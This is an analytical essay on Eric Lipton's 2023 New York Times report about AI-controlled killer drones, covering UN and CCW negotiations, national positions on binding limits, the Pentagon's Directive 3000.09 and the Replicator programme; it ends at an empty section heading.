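# Eric Lipton's 2023 report on AI-controlled killer drones and the debate over limits

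## What did Lipton report, and how was the story received?

On 21 November 2023 The New York Times published Eric Lipton's *As A.I.-Controlled Killer Drones Become Reality, Nations Debate Limits*, a news report from the United Nations in New York. Lipton, an investigative reporter in the paper's Washington bureau, has won four Pulitzer Prizes and has covered Pentagon spending, among other subjects. His main claim was that weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves were close to use and that many governments wanted binding international rules on them, while the United States, Russia and several other military powers resisted any new law.

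### The weapons and the forum

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. This wording follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. States have no common definition, so two negotiators can use the same term for different machines. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have not agreed on one, and UN Geneva (2025) reported that this was still the case eleven years after diplomats first met on the subject.

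Several familiar weapons look similar but differ in who, or what, picks the target. A person decides what a remotely piloted drone strikes, even from far away, so Human Rights Watch (2023) counts such aircraft as semi-autonomous. A land mine has no operator when it kills, but it doesn't select a target in any useful sense, since it explodes under whoever sets it off. With a radar-guided missile such as the American AIM-120, the crew chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile's own radar then corrects its course. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, calls this autonomy "limited", according to *¿Cuáles son los riesgos del armamento que funciona con IA?* (Cruz, 2024), a Mexican university note on an explainer that Lipton wrote the same week.

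*Ethical Terminators, or how DoD learned to stop worrying and love AI* (Breaking Defense, 2023) explains that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have had a fully automatic mode for decades because Cold War commanders feared more incoming bombers and missiles than people could track. Their software follows fixed if-then rules. Machine learning can sort much messier data, which makes it increasingly possible to aim at a vehicle half hidden by terrain or a person under cover. Lipton made roughly the same distinction between automatic weapons, which were old, and artificial intelligence that could process information and then decide, which was new.

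The "U.N. committee in Geneva" in Lipton's report is the Group of Governmental Experts, in which states discuss autonomous weapons and draft texts. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through added protocols. A new protocol would be legally binding on the states that joined it, but the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

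The UN General Assembly in New York decides by majority, and no state has a veto there, so supporters of a ban could outvote its opponents. Its resolutions can ask for a report or call for talks, but they do not bind states as a treaty does. Supporters could negotiate binding law in Geneva, where a single opponent could stop them.

### What Lipton argued, and on whose word

Lipton began by reporting that drones still generally relied on human operators for lethal missions, but that software in development would soon let them find and select targets more on their own. Jamming in Ukraine had hastened the shift, since a drone that needs no radio link can keep flying when the enemy jams the signal. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced that summer that the military would field autonomous systems in the "multiple thousands" within two years.

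Lipton reported that the United States would accept nonbinding guidelines but, like Russia, Australia and Israel, saw no need for new law. Arms control advocates said China wanted a legal limit so narrow that it would have little effect. In early November, Austria had won broad support for a plan that asked the UN secretary-general for a report on the weapons. But the plan deferred to the major powers by leaving the detailed talks in Geneva, where states had just given themselves until the end of 2025 to keep studying the topic. Lipton also set out the voluntary American policies and the arguments for and against the weapons, and closed with a warning from Austria's negotiator that people would one day ask why nobody had acted in time.

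Nine people speak by name, five of them American:

- **Diplomats and a head of government:** Alexander Kmentt, Austria's chief negotiator; Joshua Dorosin, chief international agreements officer at the State Department; Konstantin Vorontsov, deputy head of the Russian delegation to the UN; Khalil Hashmi, an ambassador of Pakistan; and Gaston Browne, prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda.
- **Senior US officials:** Hicks; Bonnie Denise Jenkins, an under secretary of state; and Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary.
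- **An analyst:** Thomas X. Hammes, a retired Marine officer at the Pentagon's National Defense University.

Lipton interviewed Kmentt, Kendall and Hammes, along with some unnamed Air Force generals. Most of the other quotations come from meetings, speeches and official statements. He quoted no campaigners and nobody from China, Israel or Australia, and he mostly paraphrased the case against the weapons as the view of "some arms control advocates and diplomats". The report is close to first-hand on the negotiations but thinner on the machines, since Lipton named no AI-controlled weapon, described no test and quoted no engineer.

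Later events can confirm or refute two of the report's claims. The first is that autonomous drones that kill without human approval were "approaching reality". The second is that the UN process "seems unlikely to yield substantive new legally binding restrictions", with little chance of progress "anytime soon". Neither claim has a deadline, but Hicks's two-year timeframe and the end of 2025 for the UN process in Geneva, both mentioned in the report, can serve as rough ones. The headline also makes a stronger claim than the article, since the drones "become reality" in the headline but are only on the way in the second paragraph.

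Lipton wrote that two other recent events gave the question of autonomous weapons "new urgency". OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a dispute that seemed to be about whether the company took the dangers of AI seriously enough; Altman returned on the day the report appeared. The week before, American and Chinese officials had discussed limits on AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. Both events had put the control of AI on front pages, which made it easier to present a slow negotiation in a basement conference room as news.

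The OpenAI dispute and the American-Chinese agreement are weak evidence about weapons. The dispute was about the company's pace and caution. The agreement was looser than Lipton's readers might suppose. In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank event, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, described it as an agreement to hold conversations about AI safety and general AI capabilities. Breaking Defense reported that experts expected nuclear command to come up first, but even a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons would not have covered other autonomous weapons.

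### Reprints and retellings

Other newspapers, including The Boston Globe and the Santa Fe New Mexican, reprinted the report under their own headlines. Modern Diplomacy's *A.I.-controlled killer drones become reality* (2023) changed the report more, cutting the passage that names the states opposed to new law, all the American and Russian negotiators' remarks, and the interviews with Kendall and Hammes. In the original, "some arms control advocates and diplomats disagree" with Hammes, who had called it a moral imperative for democracies to build the weapons. With his interview gone, they seem to disagree with a plain description of what AI does.

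Business Insider went further, making the UN debate background to a story about American intentions. Its headline was "The Pentagon is moving toward letting AI weapons autonomously decide to kill humans". The trade digest OODA Loop passed the story on under the same headline, and when the user return2ozma posted the article on the discussion site Lemmy, it drew about 250 comments.

Small details suggest that some outlets relied on another account of Lipton's article. OODA Loop, Legal Insurrection's *Pentagon Moving Toward Use of AI-Controlled Killer Drones* and Spiel Times' *Pentagon to allow AI controlled drones decide human targets* all use the same sentence about drones that can "make autonomous decisions about whether to kill human targets". The last two credit the news to the Times, but Lipton never wrote that sentence. OODA Loop and the media company Valuetainment also list Israel among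 the countries developing the weapons, whereas Lipton mentions it only as an opponent of new law.

Outlets that repeated Lipton's story distorted the legal question more than any other part. The choice was between a treaty and guidelines, but OODA Loop and Valuetainment both describe it as one between a binding UN resolution and a non-binding one. Valuetainment also says the American delegation proposed extending human rights law to the victims of drone attacks, which nobody had proposed. Part of the confusion came from Lipton, who wrote that the Americans relied on existing "human rights laws." The rules in question, on sparing civilians and avoiding disproportionate harm, belong to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

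The headlines also grew firmer, from "moving toward letting" to "to allow". They had some basis, since Kendall told Lipton that machines would eventually need the power to take lethal action on their own. But the Pentagon had no ban to lift. Horowitz explained at the CSIS event that the Pentagon's directive didn't prohibit any weapon system and required senior review for certain kinds.

The Western Journal, a conservative site, kept many of Lipton's quotations in its version, *Pentagon Seriously Considering Allowing AI-Enabled Drones to Autonomously Target Humans*, so readers can compare it closely with his report.

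| Point | Lipton | The Western Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Nations debate limits on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon considers letting drones target humans |
| State of the technology | Drones generally still need human operators for lethal missions | Drones in Ukraine already strike without a human order, according to Forbes |
| China | Wants any legal limit to be very narrow, advocates say | Works against global rules, like the United States and Russia |
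| Pentagon policy | Senior approval, a defined area, a limited time and a means of deactivation | Gives the policy's title and none of these conditions |
| Kendall's forecast | Machines will need to kill on their own, with human oversight of how forces deploy them | Control will pass to the drones sooner or later; no mention of oversight |
| UN talks | Support for a UN report, a veto in Geneva, study until the end of 2025 | The UN is trying to make rules; no vote, veto or timetable |
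| Austria's negotiator | Alexander Kmentt | Kmentt at first, "Kennett" near the end |

Most of these changes make the Pentagon appear less restrained and the UN's role smaller. In the technology row, by contrast, The Western Journal added a named weapon, which Lipton's report lacked. This was the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that, Forbes had reported, could find and attack 64 types of Russian equipment and had already done so without an operator's command where jamming was heavy. If that report was right, part of what Lipton's second paragraph described as the future had already happened when he wrote it.

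### Readers, critics and scholars

The Western Journal also quoted an X user who saw the news as the birth of Skynet, the AI network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. A commenter at Legal Insurrection made the same joke, writing "Skynet is pleased", but the rest of that thread was divided. A builder of robotic welding cells called the fear of AI irrational and asked whether a drone would mistake friends for enemies more often than human pilots do. Another reader wanted to keep a person in the loop because a person can sense that something is wrong when the sensors report a terrorist. On Lemmy, readers of the Business Insider version asked whether such weapons belonged in the same category as land mines or air-to-air missiles. Lipton had dealt with that objection in one short paragraph, which Business Insider's readers may never have seen.

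The most considered criticism came from the newsletter Indignity. *Delivering payloads like never before*, published in late November, disputed Hammes's "moral imperative" and the promise, which Hammes had borrowed from Hicks, that autonomous systems would put fewer people in the line of fire. It argued that a country opens new lines of fire more easily when it exposes fewer people to danger. It cited Israel's bombing of Gaza as a case where advanced equipment had not made a war precise. The argument concerns how governments use such weapons and does not challenge Lipton's reporting.

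On 6 December Michael Klare (2023), in *The Pentagon's Rush to Deploy AI-Enabled Weapons Is Going to Kill Us All*, covered the same dispute for The Nation. He opened, as Lipton nearly had, with the struggle at OpenAI, but the two probably worked separately. Klare mentions neither Lipton nor the Times, quotes remarks that Kmentt made to The Nation, and takes Jenkins's words from a presentation at the UN on 13 November. He also explains the difference between consensus in the CCW and majority voting in the Assembly. He gives the vote in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, as 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, where Lipton had written only of broad support. Klare dates the vote to 12 October, while Lipton correctly places Austria's success in early November; the committee voted on 1 November.

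No official reply to Lipton, correction or published reader's letter has come to light. Kendall returned to the subject at a defence forum on 2 December, but Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023) does not present his remarks as an answer to the article. The next month, Horowitz joked that outsiders had thought the Pentagon was "building killer robots in the basement", but he was explaining why the department had revised its directive in January 2023, ten months before Lipton wrote.

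Scholars seem to have paid the report equally little attention. The only academic response found is the note by Cruz for the economics institute of Mexico's national university. It summarises Lipton's explainer on the history of automatic weapons, which the Times published in Spanish on 24 November. No journal article citing Lipton's report from the UN has been found.

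## What limits did the different countries want, and why?

In 2019 the governments in the Geneva talks agreed by consensus that international humanitarian law applied to autonomous weapons, but in 2023 they disagreed about whether that law was enough. A clear majority wanted a new legally binding agreement, according to the law-journal article *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), but the talks could adopt one only by consensus.

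### The United States and Russia

The American delegation argued that rules for autonomous weapons already existed and that states needed guidance on how to apply them. In March 2023, it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in submitting the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists Poland as a seventh sponsor of the May version.

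The March text first prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Developers must not design a system to target civilians, to carry out attacks that would always harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain, or to make attacks for which its commanders and operators would bear no responsibility. For other weapons, the text restates existing law and adds advice. Commanders must not order an attack if they judge that the civilian harm would be excessive. States should test their systems, train the users and consider features such as self-deactivation or limits on operating time and area. No article requires a person to approve each target. Soldiers may rely on the machine's choice if they do so in good faith and with due diligence, and the urgency of the situation can affect whether that reliance is lawful.

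Article 7 rules out any new legal obligation. That helps explain Joshua Dorosin's remark in May, quoted by Lipton, that the word "must" would be "very difficult for our delegation to accept". The draft articles use "must" several times, so the Americans could evidently accept the word in a text that restated existing duties, but they resisted it where it would add a new one.

Russia took a harder position in its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). It considered existing law sufficient, opposed both a treaty and a moratorium, and thought it premature even to negotiate rules of conduct. Two years later, Konstantin Vorontsov was still telling diplomats in New York that it was not "really the right time". Russia did accept that people should keep control over the weapons, but it wanted each state to choose how, and it denied that people had to operate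 a weapon directly to control it effectively. It also conceded that limits on a weapon's tasks and targets, and on where and how long it operates, could make it more predictable. Many treaty supporters wanted the same limits, but Russia objected to anyone else setting them.

Israel's delegates went further on one point, arguing in March 2023 that humanitarian law did not require human control over weapons, according to *Taking on the War-Builders*, a critical account of that session by the campaigner Ray Acheson (2023).

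### China's narrow ban

Unlike the United States and Russia, China proposed a ban. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divided the weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and gave the unacceptable kind five basic features:

1. It carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
3. Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
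4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China suggested a treaty banning weapons that have all five features, modeled on the CCW protocol on blinding lasers. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, interprets this to mean that a weapon lacking any one of the features would stay legal.

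Few real weapons come close to having all five features. The Israeli Harpy drone flies to an area and searches for a class of targets by their electromagnetic signals, without further orders from its operator. It is lethal and largely autonomous, but it doesn't attack just any target, and it follows a program that its users load before launch. An old-fashioned land mine kills whoever steps on it and can't be recalled, but it doesn't learn. A weapon with all five features would be of little use even to its owner, who could not aim it, recall it or predict what it would do next. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks that don't distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so China's ban would have added very little. The arms control advocates in Lipton's report described the Chinese position fairly.

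Researchers whose interviews appear in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* found that Chinese delegates did not consider the definition narrow. The delegates expected weapons with no human oversight to exist soon, especially in countries such as the United States. That is a fair answer about the second feature, the lack of human oversight, but it doesn't explain why a banned weapon must also be unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to develop beyond its design.

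### The states that wanted a treaty

Many smaller states feared that the weapons would spread before anyone had agreed on rules. Gaston Browne of Antigua and Barbuda called them "a looming reality", and Pakistan's Khalil Hashmi warned that time to act was running out. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean states, which produced the Belén Communiqué. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the communiqué in *States make progress on policy at UN discussions* as part of the momentum towards a treaty. Austria, Argentina, Costa Rica, New Zealand and Switzerland were among the 23 states that had already asked the expert group, in their *Working paper* (2022), to recognise the "centrality of the human element in the use of force". In July 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026.

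Support for human control was broader than support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) counted nearly 100 states that had acknowledged the importance of human control over force, while Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) reported that more than 70 considered a new treaty necessary.

Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), one of the more detailed, would ban any weapon that makes decisions about using force without human control, and any weapon whose effects people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits of time and space, and only where no civilians are present. A person would have to be able to interrupt them at every stage. The American approach relied partly on national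 weapons reviews, which Pakistan called useful but insufficient because other countries could not verify them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had recommended a similar structure in May 2021. After a user activates an autonomous weapon, it strikes when its sensors register something that fits a general "target profile", so the user does not choose the specific target and may not know when or where the strike will come. The ICRC therefore wanted states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all those designed or used to apply force against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on how long and over what area they operate, and on their use near civilians. It also wanted humans to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off.

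The campaigners at Stop Killer Robots make a similar proposal in *Our policies*, but their test is meaningful human control. They would ban systems that nobody can meaningfully control, for example because there is no limit on where or how long they can operate. They would also ban systems that target people, even under human control, because they argue that sensors reduce people to objects. All other systems would come under "positive obligations", or duties to keep them under control through their design and use.

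Governments that otherwise disagreed sharply, including China and France, proposed banning some weapons and regulating the rest, but much depended on which weapons each would ban. France would ban only those that operate wholly outside human control and a chain of command. Acheson reports that the British group Article 36 called this definition "fantastical" because someone always has to deploy a weapon.

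### "Meaningful human control" or a "chain of command"

According to UNODA, the phrase "meaningful human control" entered the CCW talks in 2013. Dorosin objected that it was ambiguous, asked negotiators to "avoid vague, overarching terminology" and preferred "within a responsible human chain of command". Russia also rejected the phrase, saying that it had little to do with law and risked politicising the talks.

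The American concern about vagueness had some basis. Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?* describes a similar problem with the phrase "human in the loop". Some experts take it to mean that a person must see each target before a strike and be able to cancel it. Others would accept a person programming a description of the target into the weapon and then releasing it. Human Rights Watch tried to define meaningful human control more precisely by dividing it into decision-making, technological and operational parts, but states had not agreed on what any of the parts required.

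The American phrase was hardly more exact as a limit on machines, because any weapon that an officer lawfully orders into action operates within a chain of command, whatever it does afterwards. The phrase identifies who must answer for an attack, whereas "meaningful human control" was meant to settle how much that person has to know and be able to do during the attack.

The main conclusion of the expert group's May session still used the word "must", but only to say that states must not use these weapons if the weapons cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. This adds nothing, and Moyes (2023) rightly calls it circular in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*. The group also said that states should limit targets, duration, area and scale, but only "where necessary". The chair's draft had required systems to be predictable, reliable,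 understandable, explainable and traceable. According to the ICRC, most delegations supported that requirement, but the final conclusions left it out.

The American papers also confirm that Lipton's report should have said "international humanitarian law" (IHL) instead of "human rights laws". The draft articles name IHL in their title, and a statement by the United States (2020) lists an earlier American paper called "Implementing IHL in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems". American diplomats did bring up human rights law in the United States' *U.S. Delegation Statement on Overarching Issues* (2015), but they connected it with policing, border control and crowd control.

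The slip matters because the laws of war let soldiers attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, while human rights law generally lets police kill only to protect life. It also obscures a dispute. Acheson complains that the states developing the weapons wanted to keep human rights law out of the Geneva talks.

### An invented case: the drone that loses its link

Suppose a commander sends a drone into a defined area for 30 minutes to find and strike armoured vehicles. After ten minutes, enemy jamming cuts the radio link. The drone can still recognise and attack vehicles, but nobody can view its sensor feed or call it back.

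| Proposal | May the drone keep attacking? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US-backed draft articles | Yes, if the commander made a lawful judgment before launch | Monitoring is one possible precaution, and no article requires a live link |
| Russia | Yes | Each state chooses its form of control, and the official who ordered the mission is responsible |
| China | No ban applies, but the drone's status is unclear | It lacks several "unacceptable" features, but humans cannot suspend it at any time, as an "acceptable" weapon requires |
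| Pakistan | No | A person must be able to interrupt it at every stage |
| ICRC | Probably not | The target type, time and area fit its limits, but nobody can intervene or deactivate the drone |
| Stop Killer Robots | Open | The limits on time and place help, but the answer depends on what meaningful control requires once the link is gone |

Pakistan's text might forbid the mission from the start if "human control over the decision to use force" means that a person must approve each attack. The ICRC's ban on attacking people would probably not apply, even though the vehicles have crews, because the drone looks for vehicles and the ICRC's restrictions allow some strikes on military objects.

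The United States and Russia would let a person make the decisive judgment before launch. Pakistan wants a person to be able to intervene until the end. Under Pakistan's rule, the enemy would have an easy defence, because every drone in the area would have to stop if its link were jammed. Under the American rule, nobody would notice if a column of refugees drove into the area just after the link failed. The commander could program the drone to fly home when it loses contact. That would meet most of these objections, but the enemy could still stop the attack by jamming.

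### The arguments for and against a treaty

The United States argued that smart weapons "have been shown to reduce risks of harm to civilians". Japan expected faster data processing to make targeting more accurate, and Russia said that machines, unlike soldiers, cannot panic. Cuba's delegates replied that the human tendency to panic might be a good thing, according to Human Rights Watch. The American argument is strongest for weapons that steer accurately to a target a person has chosen. A weapon that chooses its own target must also identify it correctly, which depends heavily on the sensor.

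Zak Kallenborn, a security analyst, told Scientific American that a weapon homing in on a powerful radar signal is fairly safe, because a child walking down the street won't be carrying one. A weapon with only a camera is much more prone to error. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) describes an experiment in which image-recognition software repeatedly mistook a turtle for a rifle. Klare also points out that fighters in recent wars have armed ordinary pickup trucks and covered them with tarpaulins. Better software may prevent some of these mistakes, but armed forces publish so little about how their AI weapons perform that outsiders cannot check either side's claims. The evidence supports limits by type of target more clearly than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

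Some critics object to machines deciding to kill people, however accurate the machines are. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) holds that only a moral agent who understands the value of human life may decide to end one, and that any death an algorithm decides on is therefore arbitrary. Human Rights Watch makes the same objection, even to a machine that never errs, in a report quoted by the news site Common Dreams.

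Thomas X. Hammes, the retired Marine officer whom Lipton interviewed, answered this kind of argument in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*. He argued that being killed by a machine is no less dignified than being killed by a tired, angry or prejudiced soldier, and he stressed that people still program and launch the weapon. His first point compares outcomes, which the critics had set aside. His second is the better reply, but it works only if the person launching the weapon knows enough about what it will attack.

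Hammes similarly said that the operator and the commander are accountable, as they are for any other weapon. Bonnie Docherty, a human rights lawyer at Harvard, told Scientific American that it would be legally difficult and arguably unfair to hold an operator responsible for what a system did on its own. The American draft articles are consistent with Hammes's view and forbid designs that would break the link between the attack and the people who ordered it. They don't explain how a court would establish that an operator should have foreseen a particular error.

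Pakistan's main worry was escalation. Like the newsletter Indignity, it expected countries that risk few of their own soldiers to start wars more readily. It added that the temptation to strike first could turn a crisis into a spiral of reprisals. The first concern also applies to remotely piloted drones, which keep their crews out of danger too. Autonomy adds speed and removes the moment when a person might hold back. Klare gives the example of a swarm of American drones hunting for submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which leads Russia or China to fire the missiles before it loses them. Supporters of the weapons count the lower risk to soldiers as a benefit.

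Hammes based his case for a "moral imperative" mainly on the consequences of losing. He thought sending citizens to war without the weapons to win was about as unethical a decision as a government could make. Ukraine had ordered 200,000 drones for 2023 and trained 10,000 pilots. Autonomy helps drones resist jamming, and Hammes thought it was also the only practical way to fly thousands of them at once. He accepted one limit, which was to refuse autonomous weapons when analysts have days or weeks to study a single target, as they did in many American drone strikes. His argument therefore applies to large, fast wars and doesn't rule out a treaty restricting the weapons elsewhere.

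It also does not show that democracies would lose under a treaty that their rivals also kept. Hammes doubted that rivals would keep one. He cited a medieval pope's ban on crossbows and the naval treaty after the First World War, and argued that such measures had only briefly slowed the spread of effective weapons. Pakistan also feared falling behind, but it concluded that common rules were needed, because without them every state would feel obliged to arm itself and an arms race would follow.

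Alexander Kmentt conceded to Lipton that the UN had trouble enforcing its existing treaties on war, but argued that states need a law against murder even though people will always commit it. The comparison rebuts the claim that a rule is useless unless everyone obeys it. It is weaker on enforcement, because a state can decline to join a treaty, unlike a murderer, who is bound by criminal law regardless. Cheating would also be hard to detect. Kallenborn pointed out that a government could change a few lines of code to let a machine decide to attack, then restore the old code when inspectors came, so investigators might have to rely on weapons captured or shot down in war. Kmentt also exaggerated when he called the field "completely unregulated", since even the treaty's opponents accepted that humanitarian law applied.

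## What role does the Pentagon require humans to play?

The United States based its case against a treaty partly on its own rules. The most important is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, whose office drafted the revision, called it "not a major policy change". The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but people can exercise that judgment before launch and don't have to approve each strike.

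### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense counts a weapon that picks its own targets as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The hypothetical drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles would therefore be autonomous even with a working radio link. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed craft.

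The Pentagon's directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", but it does impose several practical duties.

Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If they later change the software, they must check that the safety features still work. The aim is to reduce the risk of hitting the wrong people or objects "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the directive allows some risk for the sake of the mission.

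A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off, and controls that distinguish their actions from the machine's.

Three senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The first reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check whether the design allows human judgment, keeps to the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to anything other than the target. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers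 then look for evidence that the safeguards work, that operators have adequate training, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it acts in unintended ways. Both rounds include a legal review.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment;
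- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous craft, if they meet the same two conditions;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, though not the standard of human judgment.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the review.

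### Why nobody has to approve each strike

The Pentagon's definitions indicate that it does not require a person to choose every target. If a person chooses every target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Requiring that review for autonomous weapons makes sense only if the Pentagon is prepared to approve some that select targets on their own.

Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the drafters also deliberately left out the words "human in the loop." One of his examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected American warships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but, as with Patriot and Aegis, can switch it to automatic in a massed attack. Horowitz finds human judgment in the commander's decision to use the gun and the operator's decision to switch it to automatic, after which neither of them picks individual targets.

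Horowitz then imagines a future air-to-air missile for a battle in which jamming has cut all communications. A commander authorises the attack and an operator launches the missile. Its software then looks for a target and steers into it, and nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz considers this essentially the same as firing today's AIM-120 with a more advanced seeker. But the AIM-120's crew has chosen a particular aircraft, while the operator of the imagined missile might know only what kind of aircraft it would look for.

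The directive requires commanders and operators to learn what a weapon's autonomy can and can't do. The harder question is how much a person must know at launch, and the word "appropriate" doesn't settle it. That standard still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator had "always been in the loop". The directive's text contradicts this claim if being "in the loop" means approving each target, and almost any weapon would meet the standard if it only means launching the weapon.

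### Lipton's summary and the Political Declaration

In his three-sentence summary of the directive, Lipton wrote that the Pentagon prohibits the use or even the development of any new autonomous weapon without approval from top officials. That is broadly right for weapons meant to attack, but it omits the exemptions and the waiver. It also places the first check too early. Engineers can research, build and test prototypes without senior approval, because the review comes only before formal development.

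Lipton also wrote that the weapons must operate in a defined area for limited periods. The directive sets no maximum in hours or square kilometres. A commander decides how long a weapon may operate and how far it may go, and the weapon must stay within those limits.

In his last sentence, Lipton wrote that for AI-controlled weapons, military personnel must keep "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The quoted words come from the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces. The principle concerns how the department designs AI and doesn't specify that a person must be able to reach the weapon at every moment, which matters for a weapon like Horowitz's missile. Lipton's version therefore makes the policy look somewhat stricter than it is, although he never claimed that it required a person to approve every strike.

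He also mentioned the State Department's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Washington launched in February 2023 and revised that November. The declaration offers other countries much the same approach as the directive. Dozens of governments have endorsed it, accepting that they should carry out legal reviews, test their systems, train users, have senior officials oversee the riskiest applications, and build in safeguards against unintended behaviour. It creates no legal duties and, like the directive, leaves governments free to field weapons that choose their own targets. Horowitz regards the two documents as a model for countries writing their own policies.

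### Kendall's case for letting machines decide

Air Force generals told Lipton that a person would have to approve lethal action, at least at first. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, thought machines would eventually have to act without that approval. He said that whether people insisted on "individual decisions" was "the difference between winning and losing". He doubted that America's opponents would accept such a limit and thought they would gain a huge advantage if the United States did.

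The Pentagon's directive already allowed what Kendall described. The Air Force itself chose to require human approval for its first weapons. Horowitz describes a possible next step for the collaborative combat aircraft, drones that the Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. In the first generation, a human pilot oversees the use of weapons. After testing, a later version might be sent to attack enemy bombers and fire on them by itself, and the commander who sent it would be responsible.

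Kendall's argument depends on time. If a person needs several seconds to assess each target, a large missile or drone attack can easily move faster than its defenders can respond. The Phalanx gun, which Navy ships have relied on against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea, is evidence that this problem is real. Jamming strengthens his case, because a person can't approve a strike when the communications link is down.

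The Phalanx defends a ship against objects coming straight at it, and few harmless objects do that. Horowitz, who wants the Pentagon to adopt autonomous weapons faster, expects them to work best where the battlefield is "cleaner", as in attacks on enemy ships or planes. An autonomous tank would probably need a great deal of human oversight because it would meet such varied targets and circumstances. He finds it harder still to imagine software judging whether a particular person is a combatant. Identifying combatants is the slow step in those fights, and an army that skips it will shoot faster but may not win.

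Kendall also contrasted approving every shot with approving none, but the directive includes a category in between, in which an operator supervises a weapon that chooses its own targets and can stop it when something looks wrong. Supervision requires a working link and enough time to notice a mistake, so it would help least in fast, heavily jammed battles, where Kendall's argument seems strongest.

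Kendall's argument is therefore convincing for some kinds of combat, above all defence against massed attacks, but much weaker as a general rule about war. Hammes and Pakistan also disagreed about whether opponents would hold back, and Kendall gave Lipton a prediction on this point but no evidence. Kendall has since stressed that humans must be accountable, and he returned to the subject in a 2026 book, *Lethal Autonomy*. Accountability gives a commander a strong reason to be careful before launch, but it doesn't help the commander notice that the weapon has found the wrong target.

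### Replicator and its successor

Kathleen Hicks promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years when she announced the Replicator programme in August 2023. The programme was meant to offset China's larger forces with cheap, expendable drones. By August 2025, the Pentagon had received only hundreds, according to press reports.

Many of the drones were also not the killer drones of Lipton's headline. For Replicator, the Pentagon used "autonomous" loosely enough to include craft that mainly navigate by themselves. The Switchblade 600, the first weapon it publicly named for the programme, is a small flying munition whose operator chooses the target on a video feed, which makes it semi-autonomous under the directive. The shortfall arose mostly because drones were not bought and built quickly enough, so it is little evidence of how well machines can select targets.

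The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under US Special Operations Command, took over the work. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems in the summer of 2026.

### The revision that Trump ordered

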